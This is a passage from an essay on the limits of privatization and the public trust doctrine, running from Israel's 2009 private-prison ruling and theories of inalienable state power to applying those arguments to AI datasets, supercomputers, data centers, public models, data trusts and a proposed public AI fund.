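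Beinisch's argument from liberty began with the premise that the state may take away a person's freedom only to serve an important public interest, such as deterring crime or protecting other people. A judge's sentence authorizes this, but prison staff carry it out every day by locking doors, searching cells and deciding who loses a privilege. Beinisch concluded that it matters whom the staff work for, because a company acts primarily for profit, which has nothing to do with why the inmate is there. The company's control over the inmate is therefore less legitimate than the state's, and the loss of liberty is greater, even if the two prisons hold people for the same time in the same conditions.

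The argument from dignity was that a profit-making prison turns its inmates into a means of profit. Beinisch added that institutions have a social meaning, and that in Israel handing prisoners to a company would express disrespect for them, whether or not a particular inmate felt insulted.

Israeli law allows the Knesset to limit these rights for a proper purpose if the harm is not excessive. The judges accepted that better prisons at a lower price were a proper purpose, and assumed that the company would deliver both. They also considered a French arrangement in which private firms supply services such as catering while public officers guard the inmates. This arrangement intruded less on prisoners' rights, but the judges could not say it would save as much money. The law failed only at the last stage, where Beinisch weighed the savings against the harm and decided the harm was greater.

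The judges struck down the law even though they assumed good conditions, so better conditions could not have saved it. Inspectors might have prevented beatings and filthy cells, but a private company would still have controlled the inmates. The ruling is therefore a strict inalienability rule. Even an inmate who preferred a clean private cell to a crowded public one could not have consented to the arrangement.

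It is less clear whether the judges objected to profit or to private control. Beinisch wrote mostly about profit, which leaves open whether a charity could run a prison. Justice Ayala Procaccia put more weight on the state's role as the people's representative, and on that view a charity would be no better than a company. Beinisch was also inclined to read Israel's constitutional laws as reserving a "hard core" of powers to the government, but left the question for another case.

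The judges knew that their ruling went further than any foreign court had gone, and it was expensive for the two companies behind the project. In The Jerusalem Post's *High Court prohibits privately run prison*, the chairman of one of them says they had invested 235 million shekels and were considering suing for 150 million.

### Levy's dissent

Justice Edmond Levy would have let the prison open. He thought the state had kept its power over prisoners while exchanging direct management for supervision. In his view, it was too early to know how well this would work, and the court could strike down the law later if the inspectors proved useless.

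He also doubted that the line between public and private was as clear as his colleagues believed. Israel already let private hospitals hold psychiatric patients against their will and let private firms help collect taxes. Public officials, too, respond to incentives such as promotions and pensions. And an inmate might find it easier to sue a company than the state.

Waiting would have been a sensible way to test the company's conduct, but the majority objected to the arrangement itself, and five good years would not have answered that objection. Levy saw this, and complained that by his colleagues' reasoning a seven-day feast for every inmate would have made no difference. He thought they were really concerned with what a state is for, and had presented this as a question of prisoners' rights. He went back to the philosophers Beinisch had cited and found no clear answer in them. Locke, for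 example, accepted that communities delegate power in many different ways, as long as whoever receives it is accountable to someone.

Medina makes a similar criticism in *Constitutional limits to privatization* (2010), although he thinks the outcome can be justified. He thinks the judges relied on assumptions about private companies instead of evidence, and he would have preferred a constitutional rule against privatizing core government powers. That would have been more candid, but the judges would then have had to say which powers are core, with little guidance from Israel's written law.

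### Whether a private guard can punish

Suppose a court sentences a burglar to two years in prison, but before the police arrive, a neighbor locks him in a comfortable basement for two years. The burglar has lost as much freedom as the court intended, but most people would say he has been kidnapped and that the state has not punished him.

Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, use this kind of distinction against private prisons and mercenaries. They argue that a private person can do what the state orders without acting on the state's behalf. Punishment is supposed to express the community's condemnation of a crime, so if the guard's acts are not the community's, the inmate suffers without being condemned by it. In their view, an act is the state's because of how officials work. Civil servants share a practice of putting aside their own views and following the public's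 judgment as their political superiors interpret it, and those superiors can step in at any time. A contractor instead decides for itself how to satisfy the contract.

The neighbor is an easy case because nobody authorized him. The company at Beer-Sheba would have had a statute, a permit and a contract, so Dorfman and Harel need to show that authorization is not enough. *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) extends their argument beyond prisons and armies. It argues that when companies take over public responsibilities, citizens lose their connection to the decisions and gradually stop regarding them as their own. This claim is more modest because it concerns the effect of privatization on political life over time, not whether a particular guard can punish a particular prisoner.

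The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Privatized State* (2020). She begins with Kant's idea that without a state, people would be subject to the private judgment of whoever was stronger. A legitimate government replaces that with decisions made in everyone's name. But a law or contract never settles everything, so whoever carries it out has to make some of the rules. If private companies do this, people are again subject to private judgment, even though a democratic legislature signed the contract. Because Cordelli's concern is discretion, she has little reason to object to a firm that washes a prison's sheets, but more reason to object to one that decides who goes into isolation. She could perhaps also object to an AI system that made that decision for a public agency.

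Volokh, a law professor whose earlier work the Israeli judges had cited for the mixed evidence on private prisons, considers Cordelli's book and a recent one by Dorfman and Harel the most sophisticated attempts so far to show that privatization is wrong whatever its results (Volokh 2024). But he has a strong objection to all such attempts. He argued in an earlier article that the public and private sectors differ only in how they behave, not inherently, and that people often disagree about what those differences are.

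Two guards illustrate the objection. One has an employment contract with the prison service, and the other has one with a company that the prison service has hired. Both are private individuals who took the job for the pay, and both get their authority from the state. If the first guard can punish on the public's behalf, it is hard to see why one more contract should prevent the second from doing so. Dorfman and Harel can answer that the first guard defers to public judgment and the second to an employer. But a public guard may be lazy, or belong to a union that resists every minister, while a strict contract with on-site inspectors may make a private guard follow public judgment closely. Researchers could measure how much each guard defers to it.

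I find no good reply to this objection that would save the claim that a private guard can never act for the state, and the Israeli majority did not offer one. Cordelli's argument is harder to dismiss, because it also concerns what the government can still do after it has handed over enough decisions. The state had the right to revoke the permit at Beer-Sheba, and could have used it because this was one private prison among many public ones. A government that had closed most of its own prisons and lost the staff who knew how to run them would have the same legal right, but could not use it because it would have nowhere to put the inmates.

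## Why some things should not be sold: the reasons compared

The cases told so far differ in who owned the resource, what the law did about it, and who could go to court.

| Resource | Who held title before the dispute | What the law forbade or required | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman seashore | Nobody | Builders could not shut out fishermen or keep the site once the building was gone | A fisherman whom an owner shut out |
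| Raritan oyster bed, 1821 | New Jersey, though Arnold claimed it | No private title from the old royal grant | An oysterman, when a claimant sued him |
| Chicago harbor, 1892 | The railroad, under the 1869 grant | No permanent surrender of control | The state, and later Illinois taxpayers |
| Mono Lake's streams, 1983 | The people of California, with rights of use for Los Angeles | The state must weigh the harm and protect the lake where feasible | Any member of the public |
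| Beas riverbank, 1996 | Himachal Pradesh, which had leased it to a motel | No lease of fragile land for private profit | The court, acting on its own |
| Atmosphere, US federal suits | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody in federal court |
| North Carolina's fish, 2026 | The state, for the public | The state must keep stocks viable (under appeal) | Citizens and a fishing group |
| Boca Chica Beach, 2026 | Various owners, subject to a public easement | Free public use, with no ruling on the closures | State and county officials |
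| Indian radio spectrum, 2012 and 2026 | The state, for the people | Fair allocation, and no transfer through insolvency | Citizens in 2012, the government in 2026 |
| US fissionable material, 1946–1964 | The federal government | No private ownership | The Atomic Energy Commission |
| Israeli prison, 2009 | The state | No transfer to a for-profit operator | A law school's human rights division and a retired officer |

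Legal title does little to explain why some resources stay out of full private control. Nobody owned the Roman shore, a railroad had a deed to Chicago's harbor, and nobody can have a deed to the power to imprison, yet in all three cases a private party failed to get full control. Importance doesn't explain it either, since the atmosphere matters more than an oyster bed but got less protection. If the usual story about Chicago is wrong, as Kearney and Merrill argue, the doctrine needs other support, and writers have offered at least five reasons for it.

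### Value that grows with use

Nineteenth-century American judges generally admired private property, but they kept roads and navigable water open to everyone. Carol Rose, a property scholar, tried to explain why in a 1986 essay, "The Comedy of the Commons", which she later revised in *Property and Persuasion* (Rose 1994). The title reverses the "tragedy of the commons", the worry that people will ruin whatever anyone may use for free.

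One of Rose's examples is the village dance. English courts let some villages hold their customary dances on a private field even if the owner objected. Each extra dancer gives the others another possible partner, and few people want to be first on the floor, so an owner who charged admission would keep away people the other dancers wanted there. Rose thinks trade works the same way but without a limit, because every new trader gives all the others someone else to trade with.

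Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some places become more valuable to everyone as more people use them.
2. A private owner could block that use and demand a price for value that the users had created.
3. The users are too many, and too hard to identify in advance, to get together and buy the owner out.
4. The public should therefore have a right of access that doesn't depend on the owner's consent.

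The old law of roads fits this well. The public could acquire a right of way by walking the same narrow path for many years, but not by wandering across an open field. A path may cross a dozen farms, and any one of the farmers could block it. Someone kept out of one field can usually cross another.

Rose's argument also covers Chicago's harbor, since a port attracts more trade as more ships use it. It doesn't cover the oysters in *Arnold v. Mundy*, because an oyster that Mundy takes is no longer there for anyone else. The economists Richard Agnello and Lawrence Donnelly compared public and privately leased oyster beds in 1975, and their figures implied that the average harvester would have earned about 50 percent more in 1969 if all the beds had been leased. Rose notes that lawyers always ranked the public right to fish below the right to navigate, and that fishing mostly ended up under government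 management. Her argument doesn't cover the gulls at Mono Lake either, since they gain nothing from extra visitors.

The best objection is that Rose's argument doesn't require a ban on sale. She herself reports that private companies could own toll roads in the nineteenth century, provided they let everyone on and charged only enough for a reasonable return. Railroads and grain elevators came under similar rules. If an owner must admit everyone at a fair price, the public gets nearly everything Rose argues it deserves, even when the resource is privately owned.

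Rose is also less sure about beaches than about roads. A coast with many owners gives swimmers a choice, so no single owner can hold out for a high price. The landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted thought that parks taught rich and poor to treat each other as neighbors, which would make recreation more valuable as more people joined in. Rose finds this idea attractive but admits it is hard to prove.

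### Private control of a bottleneck

Blumm and Moses (2017) argue in *The Public Trust as an Antimonopoly Doctrine* that the doctrine has always been about preventing monopoly. They trace it to John Locke, who thought nobody should take more than he could use, and to Thomas Jefferson's hope for a republic of small landholders. By the time of the Chicago case, many Americans feared the railroads' political power as well as their prices.

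The premises are that people depend on certain natural resources that have no good substitute, and that whoever controls such a resource can set the terms on which everyone else uses it. If a free society shouldn't give a private party that kind of power, its government may not create that power by granting the resource to one. Unlike Rose's argument, this one applies even if extra users don't make the resource more valuable, so it could cover oysters, deer or a lake.

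The argument against monopoly fits Chicago better than some of the other cases Blumm and Moses rely on. They count *Martin v. Waddell* as a victory over a landowner who wanted to monopolize the oysters, but the winner had an exclusive bed of his own. They also cite *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on taking certain hunted game birds out of the state. The Court said that states held wild animals in trust for all the people. In practice, the ban reserved the birds for buyers in Connecticut, and the Court overruled the decision in 1979.

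One objection is that governments can deal with monopolies in other ways, such as capping prices, requiring a company to serve everyone, or breaking it up, whether or not the public ever owned what the company controls. But competition law would have offered little protection against the Chicago grant. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, mostly concerns how companies acquire or keep a monopoly, and courts have largely exempted monopolies that a state creates. A limit on what the legislature may grant can stop a state from creating such a monopoly.

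A harder objection to answer is that banning private ownership can leave a public monopoly in place. The argument against private monopoly gives no reason to object to Los Angeles diverting water from the streams that feed Mono Lake, because the city is a public body.

Blumm and Moses also concede that the doctrine has so far only marginally affected how Americans allocate natural resources. They blame this partly on a strong legal commitment to private property and partly on judges' habit of deferring to legislatures and agencies.

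### A giveaway as a taking in reverse

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Richard Epstein thinks the same principle should apply when the government transfers public property to private parties. In 1987 he proposed a matching clause, which he repeats in *Property Rights and Governance Strategies* (Epstein 2016): "nor shall public property be transferred to private use without just compensation."

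Epstein's first premise is that public property belongs to all citizens. His second is that when a government sells it too cheaply, the buyer gains at everyone else's expense, just as a taking without full compensation makes one owner bear a cost for everyone else's benefit. He concludes that the government must get full value for what it sells. Chase (2010) reports that Epstein thought the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection was the best basis for the Chicago decision, since a sale at too low a price favors some citizens over others.

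This reason allows a sale, and Epstein dislikes the flat ban he finds in Justice Field's opinion. He argues that a trustee who might botch a sale might equally botch a lease, and that a trustee who can never sell may be stuck with the wrong assets. His example is Loyola University's plan to fill 18.5 acres of Lake Michigan, which included more than two acres of public improvements, with a path for walking and cycling. Epstein complains that one group stopped the project without the judge asking whether it was a good deal. He would let people from any state bid for oyster rights and would auction the water that Los Angeles wanted from the streams above Mono Lake.

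Of the cases in the table, the 2012 ruling on India's underpriced 2G licenses fits his rule best. The Israeli ruling fits it worst, because the judges struck down the law even though they assumed that the government was getting a good price.

Epstein also opposed the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998, which added twenty years to existing copyrights. He explains what the public owns in such a case with a story about his daughter Melissa. When she was five, her parents were spelling her name aloud and she burst into tears at the E, because she was saving it for her friend Rachel. She was thinking of refrigerator magnets, which can be in only one word at a time. But any number of people can use the letter E at once, just as they can use a novel whose copyright has expired.

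Epstein's rule implies that the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 was a giveaway. Books and films were about to become free for everyone to use, but Congress kept them in private hands for another two decades and charged the owners nothing. Epstein (2002), in *The Dubious Constitutionality of the Copyright Term Extension Act*, argued that the usual justifications for the act would not survive demanding judicial review. Rose (2003) similarly argued that the main objection to leaving land open to everyone, that people will waste it, is much weaker for ideas.

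The courts disagreed with the challengers. The trial judge confined the public trust doctrine to navigable waters, according to an article published by the Federalist Society. The US Supreme Court upheld the act in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), showing great deference to Congress, according to Shipley's *Congressional Authority over Intellectual Property Policy After Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2007).

The best objection to the full-price rule is that a high price can be a bad sign, because a buyer who plans to overcharge the public will pay more for a harbor than one who doesn't. Epstein sees the danger on rivers, where he thinks any private owner could block traffic and destroy the river's value as a route. He would therefore keep rivers open, but his reason is much closer to Rose's argument than to a rule about price.

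Epstein's rule also protects buyers, because a state that must get full value when it sells property should also pay full value when it takes the property back. Rasband (1998) describes the state's power to revoke some grants without paying as the doctrine's "promise or its peril", depending on one's perspective, and Epstein sees it mostly as a peril.

### People who cannot vote yet

One of the two forms of the argument from later generations is Field's argument that a legislature can't sell its successors' discretion. Chase reports that Douglas Grant, writing in 2001, based the Chicago decision on this principle that a state can't contract away some powers of government.

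The other version is that people who aren't born yet will need water and fish as much as anyone does now and can't object to a sale, so the present generation has no right to use up or sell what they will need. Hawaii's supreme court took this view in *Robinson v. Ariyoshi* (1982), which Blumm and Moses quote. It held that the Hawaiian kingdom had kept authority over its waters, along with a duty to maintain their "purity and flow" for future generations.

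But a permanent ban on sale also binds later generations. People in 2090 may want to sell a stretch of lakebed to pay for a hospital, and the ban would stop them. Almost every lasting government action binds later generations to some extent, including building a dam or borrowing for thirty years.

Jefferson and James Madison argued about this. In 1789 Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. He proposed that laws and public debts should lapse after nineteen years. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements can fairly be asked to help pay for them. For example, few investors would build a port that took forty years to pay off if any new legislature could take it away.

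The argument therefore supports keeping decisions reversible better than it supports never selling. Public ownership of nuclear material was reversible because Congress could end it with an ordinary statute. Justice Shiras would have said that the harbor grant was reversible too, since Illinois could buy the lakebed back. He had a point, but a state that can't afford the price can't reverse its decision in practice. Some losses, such as a fish stock dying out, can't be reversed at any price.

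### Government as a fiduciary

The last reason rests on the nature of government. Legal theorists Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle start from relationships like the one between a guardian and a child, in which one party has discretionary power over the other's affairs and the other can't easily prevent its misuse. A state has this kind of power over everyone in its territory, most of whom never agreed to it. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that such power is legitimate only if the state uses it on behalf of the people subject to it and treats them fairly. If they are right, a government owes fiduciary duties simply because it governs, so the trust doesn't need a founding document.

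Huffman, like Callies, objects that such arguments confuse the general idea that officials should serve the public with the much narrower public trust doctrine.

Huffman's objection is a good one. If a state is a fiduciary in everything it does, it holds a harbor on the same terms as a surplus office building, which it can sell. The fiduciary theory therefore explains why a government may not sell a harbor to enrich a minister, but it doesn't explain why an honest sale should be forbidden.

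The trust analogy works better for delegation. Trust law traditionally let a trustee hire a roofer but not hand over the main decisions entrusted to her. Justice Procaccia's view of the Israeli prison was similar, in that she objected to who would exercise the state's power over inmates. On this view, a state may not give away its judgment, even if it keeps title to the building.

A social version of the theory is more selective about property. Sun argues in *Toward a New Social–Political Theory of the Public Trust Doctrine* (2011) that people need shared places to develop as human beings and form communities. Citizens therefore have a fundamental right to such places, and everyone, including judges and ordinary members of the public, has some responsibility for looking after them.

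One of Sun's examples is Burholme Park in Philadelphia, which the city wanted to lease to a cancer hospital. A Pennsylvania court blocked the lease in 2008. The other reasons explain little about this dispute, because the city could have charged a fair rent, the hospital would not have controlled every park in Philadelphia, and a lease eventually ends. Sun's theory at least explains what the neighbors thought they were losing.

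It would also cover much else, since people need schools, libraries and homes to develop. If everyone is a steward, it is also unclear whom to sue when a park falls into disrepair. A private trust avoids this problem by naming a trustee.

### A toll on the only channel into a port

Suppose 1,000 ships a year enter a port through a single state-owned channel. Dredging it costs $10 million a year, which a toll of $10,000 per ship would cover. A company wants to buy the channel and charge whatever it likes. It expects 600 ships would still come at a toll of $50,000, which would bring in $30 million a year and leave $20 million after dredging. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that income is worth about $400 million.

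If the state gives the channel away, nearly all the reasons count against the deal. The company could drive off trade, it would have a monopoly, the public would get nothing, later legislatures would lose control, and no honest fiduciary would make such a gift. Only Sun's argument has little bearing here, because few people socialize in a shipping channel.

Now suppose the state holds an auction and gets the full $400 million. That satisfies Epstein's rule about price. But the price is high only because the company will charge enough to keep 400 ships away each year, so Rose and the opponents of monopoly would object as strongly as before. Epstein would probably object too, but he would have to rely on his argument about blocked rivers. Future residents would pay the toll, and whether they received any of the $400 million would depend on what the state did with it.

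If the state instead sells the channel but caps the toll at $10,000 and requires the company to admit every ship, Rose would have almost no objection left. The toll would only cover the cost, so the sale price would fall to about zero, which Epstein could accept as fair. Blumm and Moses could still worry, because the company would decide when to dredge deeper for larger ships. Field would consider the sale invalid if the contract fixed the cap and the company's powers forever, because a later legislature could not change them. A twenty-year lease on the same terms would largely meet his concern.

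The state could also keep the channel and charge $50,000 itself to avoid raising taxes. The port would still lose 400 ships, and a ban on sale would not prevent this because the state would have sold nothing. Rose could say that the money at least goes to the public that created the value, but the traders who stayed away would be no better off. A fiduciary theory might help them if the state were sacrificing the port's users to please other voters.

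### What a resource would have to be like

Rose's argument applies only if a resource becomes more valuable as more people use it, an owner can keep those people out, and they can't bargain as a group. A radio frequency fails the first condition because its users interfere with one another, but the telephone network that uses the frequency meets it.

The monopoly argument applies only to resources that people can't easily do without or get elsewhere. One oyster bed in a large bay would not qualify, but the whole bay might.

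Epstein's condition is the easiest to meet, because the public only has to own something valuable, such as the surplus office building. Property that meets it can still be sold, but only at a fair price.

The argument from later generations applies only if giving up the resource causes a lasting loss that later people can't reasonably undo. It fits a dried-up lake better than a license that expires.

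The fiduciary argument applies most clearly when a government would hand over judgment about people who can't protect themselves, such as prisoners. Sun's version applies only to places or resources that people need in order to live together.

None of these conditions depends on whether nature made the thing or a state received it on joining the union, so they could also apply to things people built, including AI capabilities. But most of the arguments concern governments that already held the resource. When a private company owns it, a court or legislature that imposes a trust may be taking the company's property, and Epstein's rule would require the public to pay for it.

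## Data, computing power and company shares: parts of AI a public body could hold

Illinois held the lakebed before granting it to the railroad, and governments today hold or pay for much of what AI developers need. Courts have not treated datasets or computers as trust property, but it is fairly easy to apply Justice Field's test to them by asking whether a grant would substantially impair the public's interest in what remains.

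### Weather records and supercomputers

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which about 35 countries support, keeps one of the best records of the world's weather. Its ERA5 dataset reconstructs the atmosphere hour by hour back to 1940, and Google DeepMind used it to train the forecasting model GraphCast. In October 2025 the centre opened its full catalogue of current forecasts to everyone, under a license that allows commercial use with credit to the source. The data is free, though companies that want fast delivery pay for that service.

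This arrangement easily passes Field's test, because Google's copy leaves the record as useful to everyone else as it was before. An exclusive license would probably fail, because denying everyone else a copy is the main way the centre could harm the public's interest in the record.

Computing power is limited, so giving it to one user leaves less for others. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government paid for and the University of Bristol runs, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and small companies in Britain can apply to use it free of charge. If a startup got 500 of the chips for three months, the public would give up less than a tenth of the machine and soon get it back. If a large company got the whole machine for five years, the university would still own it afterward, but the chips would be close to obsolete. A lease of that kind would be nearly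 a sale, whereas the public would lose very little by leasing out a lakebed for five years.

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD to build two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A department official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. Field's test doesn't fit this deal well, because the public is gaining part of a machine instead of giving one up. The public's interest depends on how large its share is and who gets priority when both sides want the machine at once.

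### Land and water for data centers

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres of county land near Tucson for $20.8 million. The buyer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build a group of data centers there called Project Blue. The land was dry and had no special public use, so the county could sell it much as it could sell a surplus office building.

The developer also wanted city water, which Tucson could supply only by annexing the site. The city council voted unanimously against annexation that August, and the developer switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. If the council had agreed, a court applying Field's test would have needed to know how much water the data centers would take and whether the city could cut them off in a drought. A guaranteed thirty-year supply would have been much like the right Los Angeles claimed above Mono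 Lake.

The Department of Energy plans to lease land for data centers instead of selling it. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including the former uranium enrichment site at Paducah, Kentucky. Leasing makes more sense for land than for chips, because the land will still be useful when the lease ends.

### A public model from Switzerland

Some governments and researchers want to go beyond lending out computers and build "public AI", AI systems that public institutions pay for and anyone may use. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released one such system, Apertus, a language model they had trained on the centre's supercomputer. They published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), the training code and the methods for assembling the data. Anyone may download Apertus, change it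 and sell products based on it. Swisscom, a mostly state-owned phone company, offers it to business customers.

The model comes in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion weights. It works only with text, but its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English. In its developers' tests at release, the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was released in July 2024. It is now far behind the best commercial models, especially at programming and at long tasks it must carry out by itself. It is useful for translation, for summaries, and for researchers who need to see exactly how a model was made. A government that wanted a public alternative to the leading models would have to spend vastly more, and keep spending as they improved.

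Apertus passes Field's test for the same reason the weather data does, but the Swiss institutions can't take back the published weights. Field objected to a legislature giving one company control that later legislatures might need. Publishing the weights gives that control to everyone, which is fairer but just as permanent. The US government had a similar problem with the design of the hydrogen bomb. Losing control matters little for Apertus, but it would matter for a public model that was very good at breaking into computers. A government could keep such a model on its own machines and let people use it under supervision, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with plutonium.

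### Personal data as a common resource

Private companies, including phone companies, social networks and taxi apps, already hold much of the data that AI companies want. Huq proposed in *The Public Trust in Data*, a 2021 law review article, that cities and states put this data in trust for the people it describes. He would start with records of where people go and later add data from social networks and household devices such as Amazon's Alexa.

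Huq thinks personal data resembles a lake more than a house. One person's trips across town are worth almost nothing to anyone else, but a city can use a million people's trips to see where it needs a bus line. The value comes from pooling the records, and the people in them created that value together without planning to. He infers that they have a collective claim to it, even though none has much of a claim alone. The data also lasts for generations, and a few companies can profit from it in ways that users can't.

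Huq admits that data differs from older trust resources such as lakes in two ways. People create data, and using it does not use it up. He has a good answer to the first difference, which is that the lakebed off Chicago needed legal protection because people had built a city next to it. He answers the second by arguing that bad uses of data can spoil the conditions around it, by increasing inequality and damaging democracy. But this gives the trust a different purpose, because the order at Mono Lake protected the lake itself, while Huq's trust would mainly protect wages, privacy and elections from what companies do with data, which ordinary laws can also do.

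A city council would begin by passing an ordinance that gave the city legal title to the data and made the public its beneficiary. The data would stay where it was. The ordinance would list the permitted uses. Companies would pay a fee or a share of their profits to use the data, and the city would have to spend that money on its residents. The city could forbid companies to train facial recognition systems on street camera footage, or let a navigation app operate only if its routes reduced traffic and pollution.

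An official called the data trustee would enforce these rules. The trustee could require a company to explain how it was using the data, ask a court to stop that use, and recover data from anyone who misused it. In an extreme case, the trustee could ask a court to dissolve the company. Private citizens could also sue, including to undo an improper sale.

Huq expects companies to object that the city is taking their property. He relies on *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that a phone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, because facts are not original to whoever collects them. If nobody owns the facts in a database, he reasons, the city takes nothing by claiming them. But a company may still protect a database as a trade secret, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property that a government can take. Huq cites the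 view that manufacturers generally can't claim trade secrets in the data from devices they have sold. That view may be right for data from a thermostat in somebody's house, but it is less obviously right for Uber's records of its own trips.

He also hopes that ownership would ease the First Amendment's limits on a state's power to decide who may use information and for what, since a state has more freedom over its own records. But a court might not accept that a company's records had become the state's merely because an ordinance declared it.

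### What the cities did

New York City has required Uber and Lyft since January 2019 to report when and where each trip starts and ends, what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. The city uses the reports to study traffic and enforce a minimum wage for drivers. Barcelona planned to require the winner of its bike-share contract to give the city data on how people use the bikes, and to let the public debate how to use the data on Decidim, an online platform for citizens. Uber voluntarily shared pickup and drop-off data in Washington, DC, through a nonprofit. Santa Clara County, California, hosts a data trust that combines records from schools and child protection agencies so that researchers can find out why some children do badly.

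Huq regards these as steps toward a public trust, and notes that New York never took title to the data. The example can also weaken his case, because New York got what it wanted with an ordinary rule about who may operate a taxi service. He replies that a trust would add an official to keep watching what happens to the data, and that a council is more likely to adopt one package of limits than a dozen separate laws. Both points are reasonable, although a city could create such an official without claiming to own the data.

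The greatest danger in the plan is that the government could misuse the data. Police could use a record of everyone's movements to find protesters or immigrants. Huq's main safeguard is to leave the data on private servers, so that a trust gives officials no new access to it. But he also considers giving the trustee "the exclusive ability to access the data", and the trustee would be a public official. Anyone trying to catch a company misusing records would probably have to look at some of them. In New York, too, the companies send their data to the city.

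Huq also points to tax records, which the government already holds under strict limits. Events in 2025 weakened that comparison. In April the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers, and the tax agency later handed over about 47,000 of them. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, finding that it had probably broken the law on the privacy of tax returns. The order supports Huq's view that courts can restrain officials, but immigration officers already had the addresses by then.

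### A trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) applies a similar idea to the writing, pictures and code that companies use to train AI. This material, the "digital commons", includes Wikipedia, scientific papers, news sites and Reddit discussions. A single writer who threatened to withhold her work would have no bargaining power, because a model trained without it would be just as good. A trust that controlled access to nearly all such work could bargain on everyone's behalf.

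The trust would be national, and its board of trustees would report to the legislature. It would collect material from the internet, along with the ratings that paid workers give to AI answers, and license both to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Inspectors would check that a developer had trained its model only on the trust's data. The trustees could also set conditions, such as regular audits or a limit on how fast users can send requests, to make it harder to flood the internet with poor material.

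The royalties would go to the people whose work the models rely on, or whose jobs they replace. Canada set a precedent with a levy on cassettes and CDs that supports its artists. Chan and colleagues see it as an advantage that royalties would rise with AI companies' revenue, so the fund would grow as AI replaced more workers. But this also creates a conflict of interest, because trustees who depend on a share of AI revenue have a reason to approve a product that puts illustrators out of work.

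The plan depends on developers being unable to get good data anywhere else. Chan and colleagues worry that developers could train models on text written by other models, and experiments by 2023 already suggested they could. Companies also have their own copies of much of the internet. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but the ruling did not allow it to keep a library of pirated ones. If other courts agree, few developers will pay a trust for text they can lawfully use by buying books, unless Congress bars them from collecting data themselves.

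The trust would also bargain with other people's property. Wikipedia's contributors have agreed to let anyone reuse their articles, but most novelists and newspapers have not. If the trust licensed a novel without asking the novelist, a public body would set the price for a use she might have refused. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a liability rule. It makes the novel easier to transfer, whereas the public trust doctrine makes a resource harder to transfer.

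### Half of every large AI company

Shares would give the public a claim on everything a company makes from its data, computers and engineers. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would put half the stock of every large AI company into a public fund. Its opening findings describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", which is similar to the reasoning behind the training-data trust.

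The U.S. Senate bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them. It would then pay a tax in new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving each existing shareholder's stake. If it later gave its employees 10 million shares, the fund would get 10 million more. The shares would come from each class in proportion, so a founder could not keep all the votes by holding a special class of stock.

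Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. Those directors could favor worker welfare, public safety or the environment over profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block most shareholder decisions but would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a vote.

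Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. That is about $1,000 per person.

But a share produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells it, and the bill forbids payments that would require selling shares. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in 2024. The commissioners might therefore have to press AI companies for profits, or spend much less than Sanders promises. They could also choose to sell shares, because the bill contains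 no general ban on doing so. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would owe nothing, but the payments to the public would shrink.

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

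### Smaller stakes, with and without control

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with President Trump and two cabinet members about giving the government a stake in the company, according to CTV News. The stake discussed was 5 percent, and OpenAI wanted the other large AI companies to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that none had shown any sign of agreeing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in early July as very preliminary. In June, Quartz (2026) had reported that nobody had worked out how a company could legally make such a transfer.

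A stake of this size would mostly be a claim on income. The government already has a similar stake in Intel, where it took 9.9 percent of the shares in August 2025. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. In U.S. Steel, by contrast, it holds a "golden share" that gives it no part of the profits but, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions.

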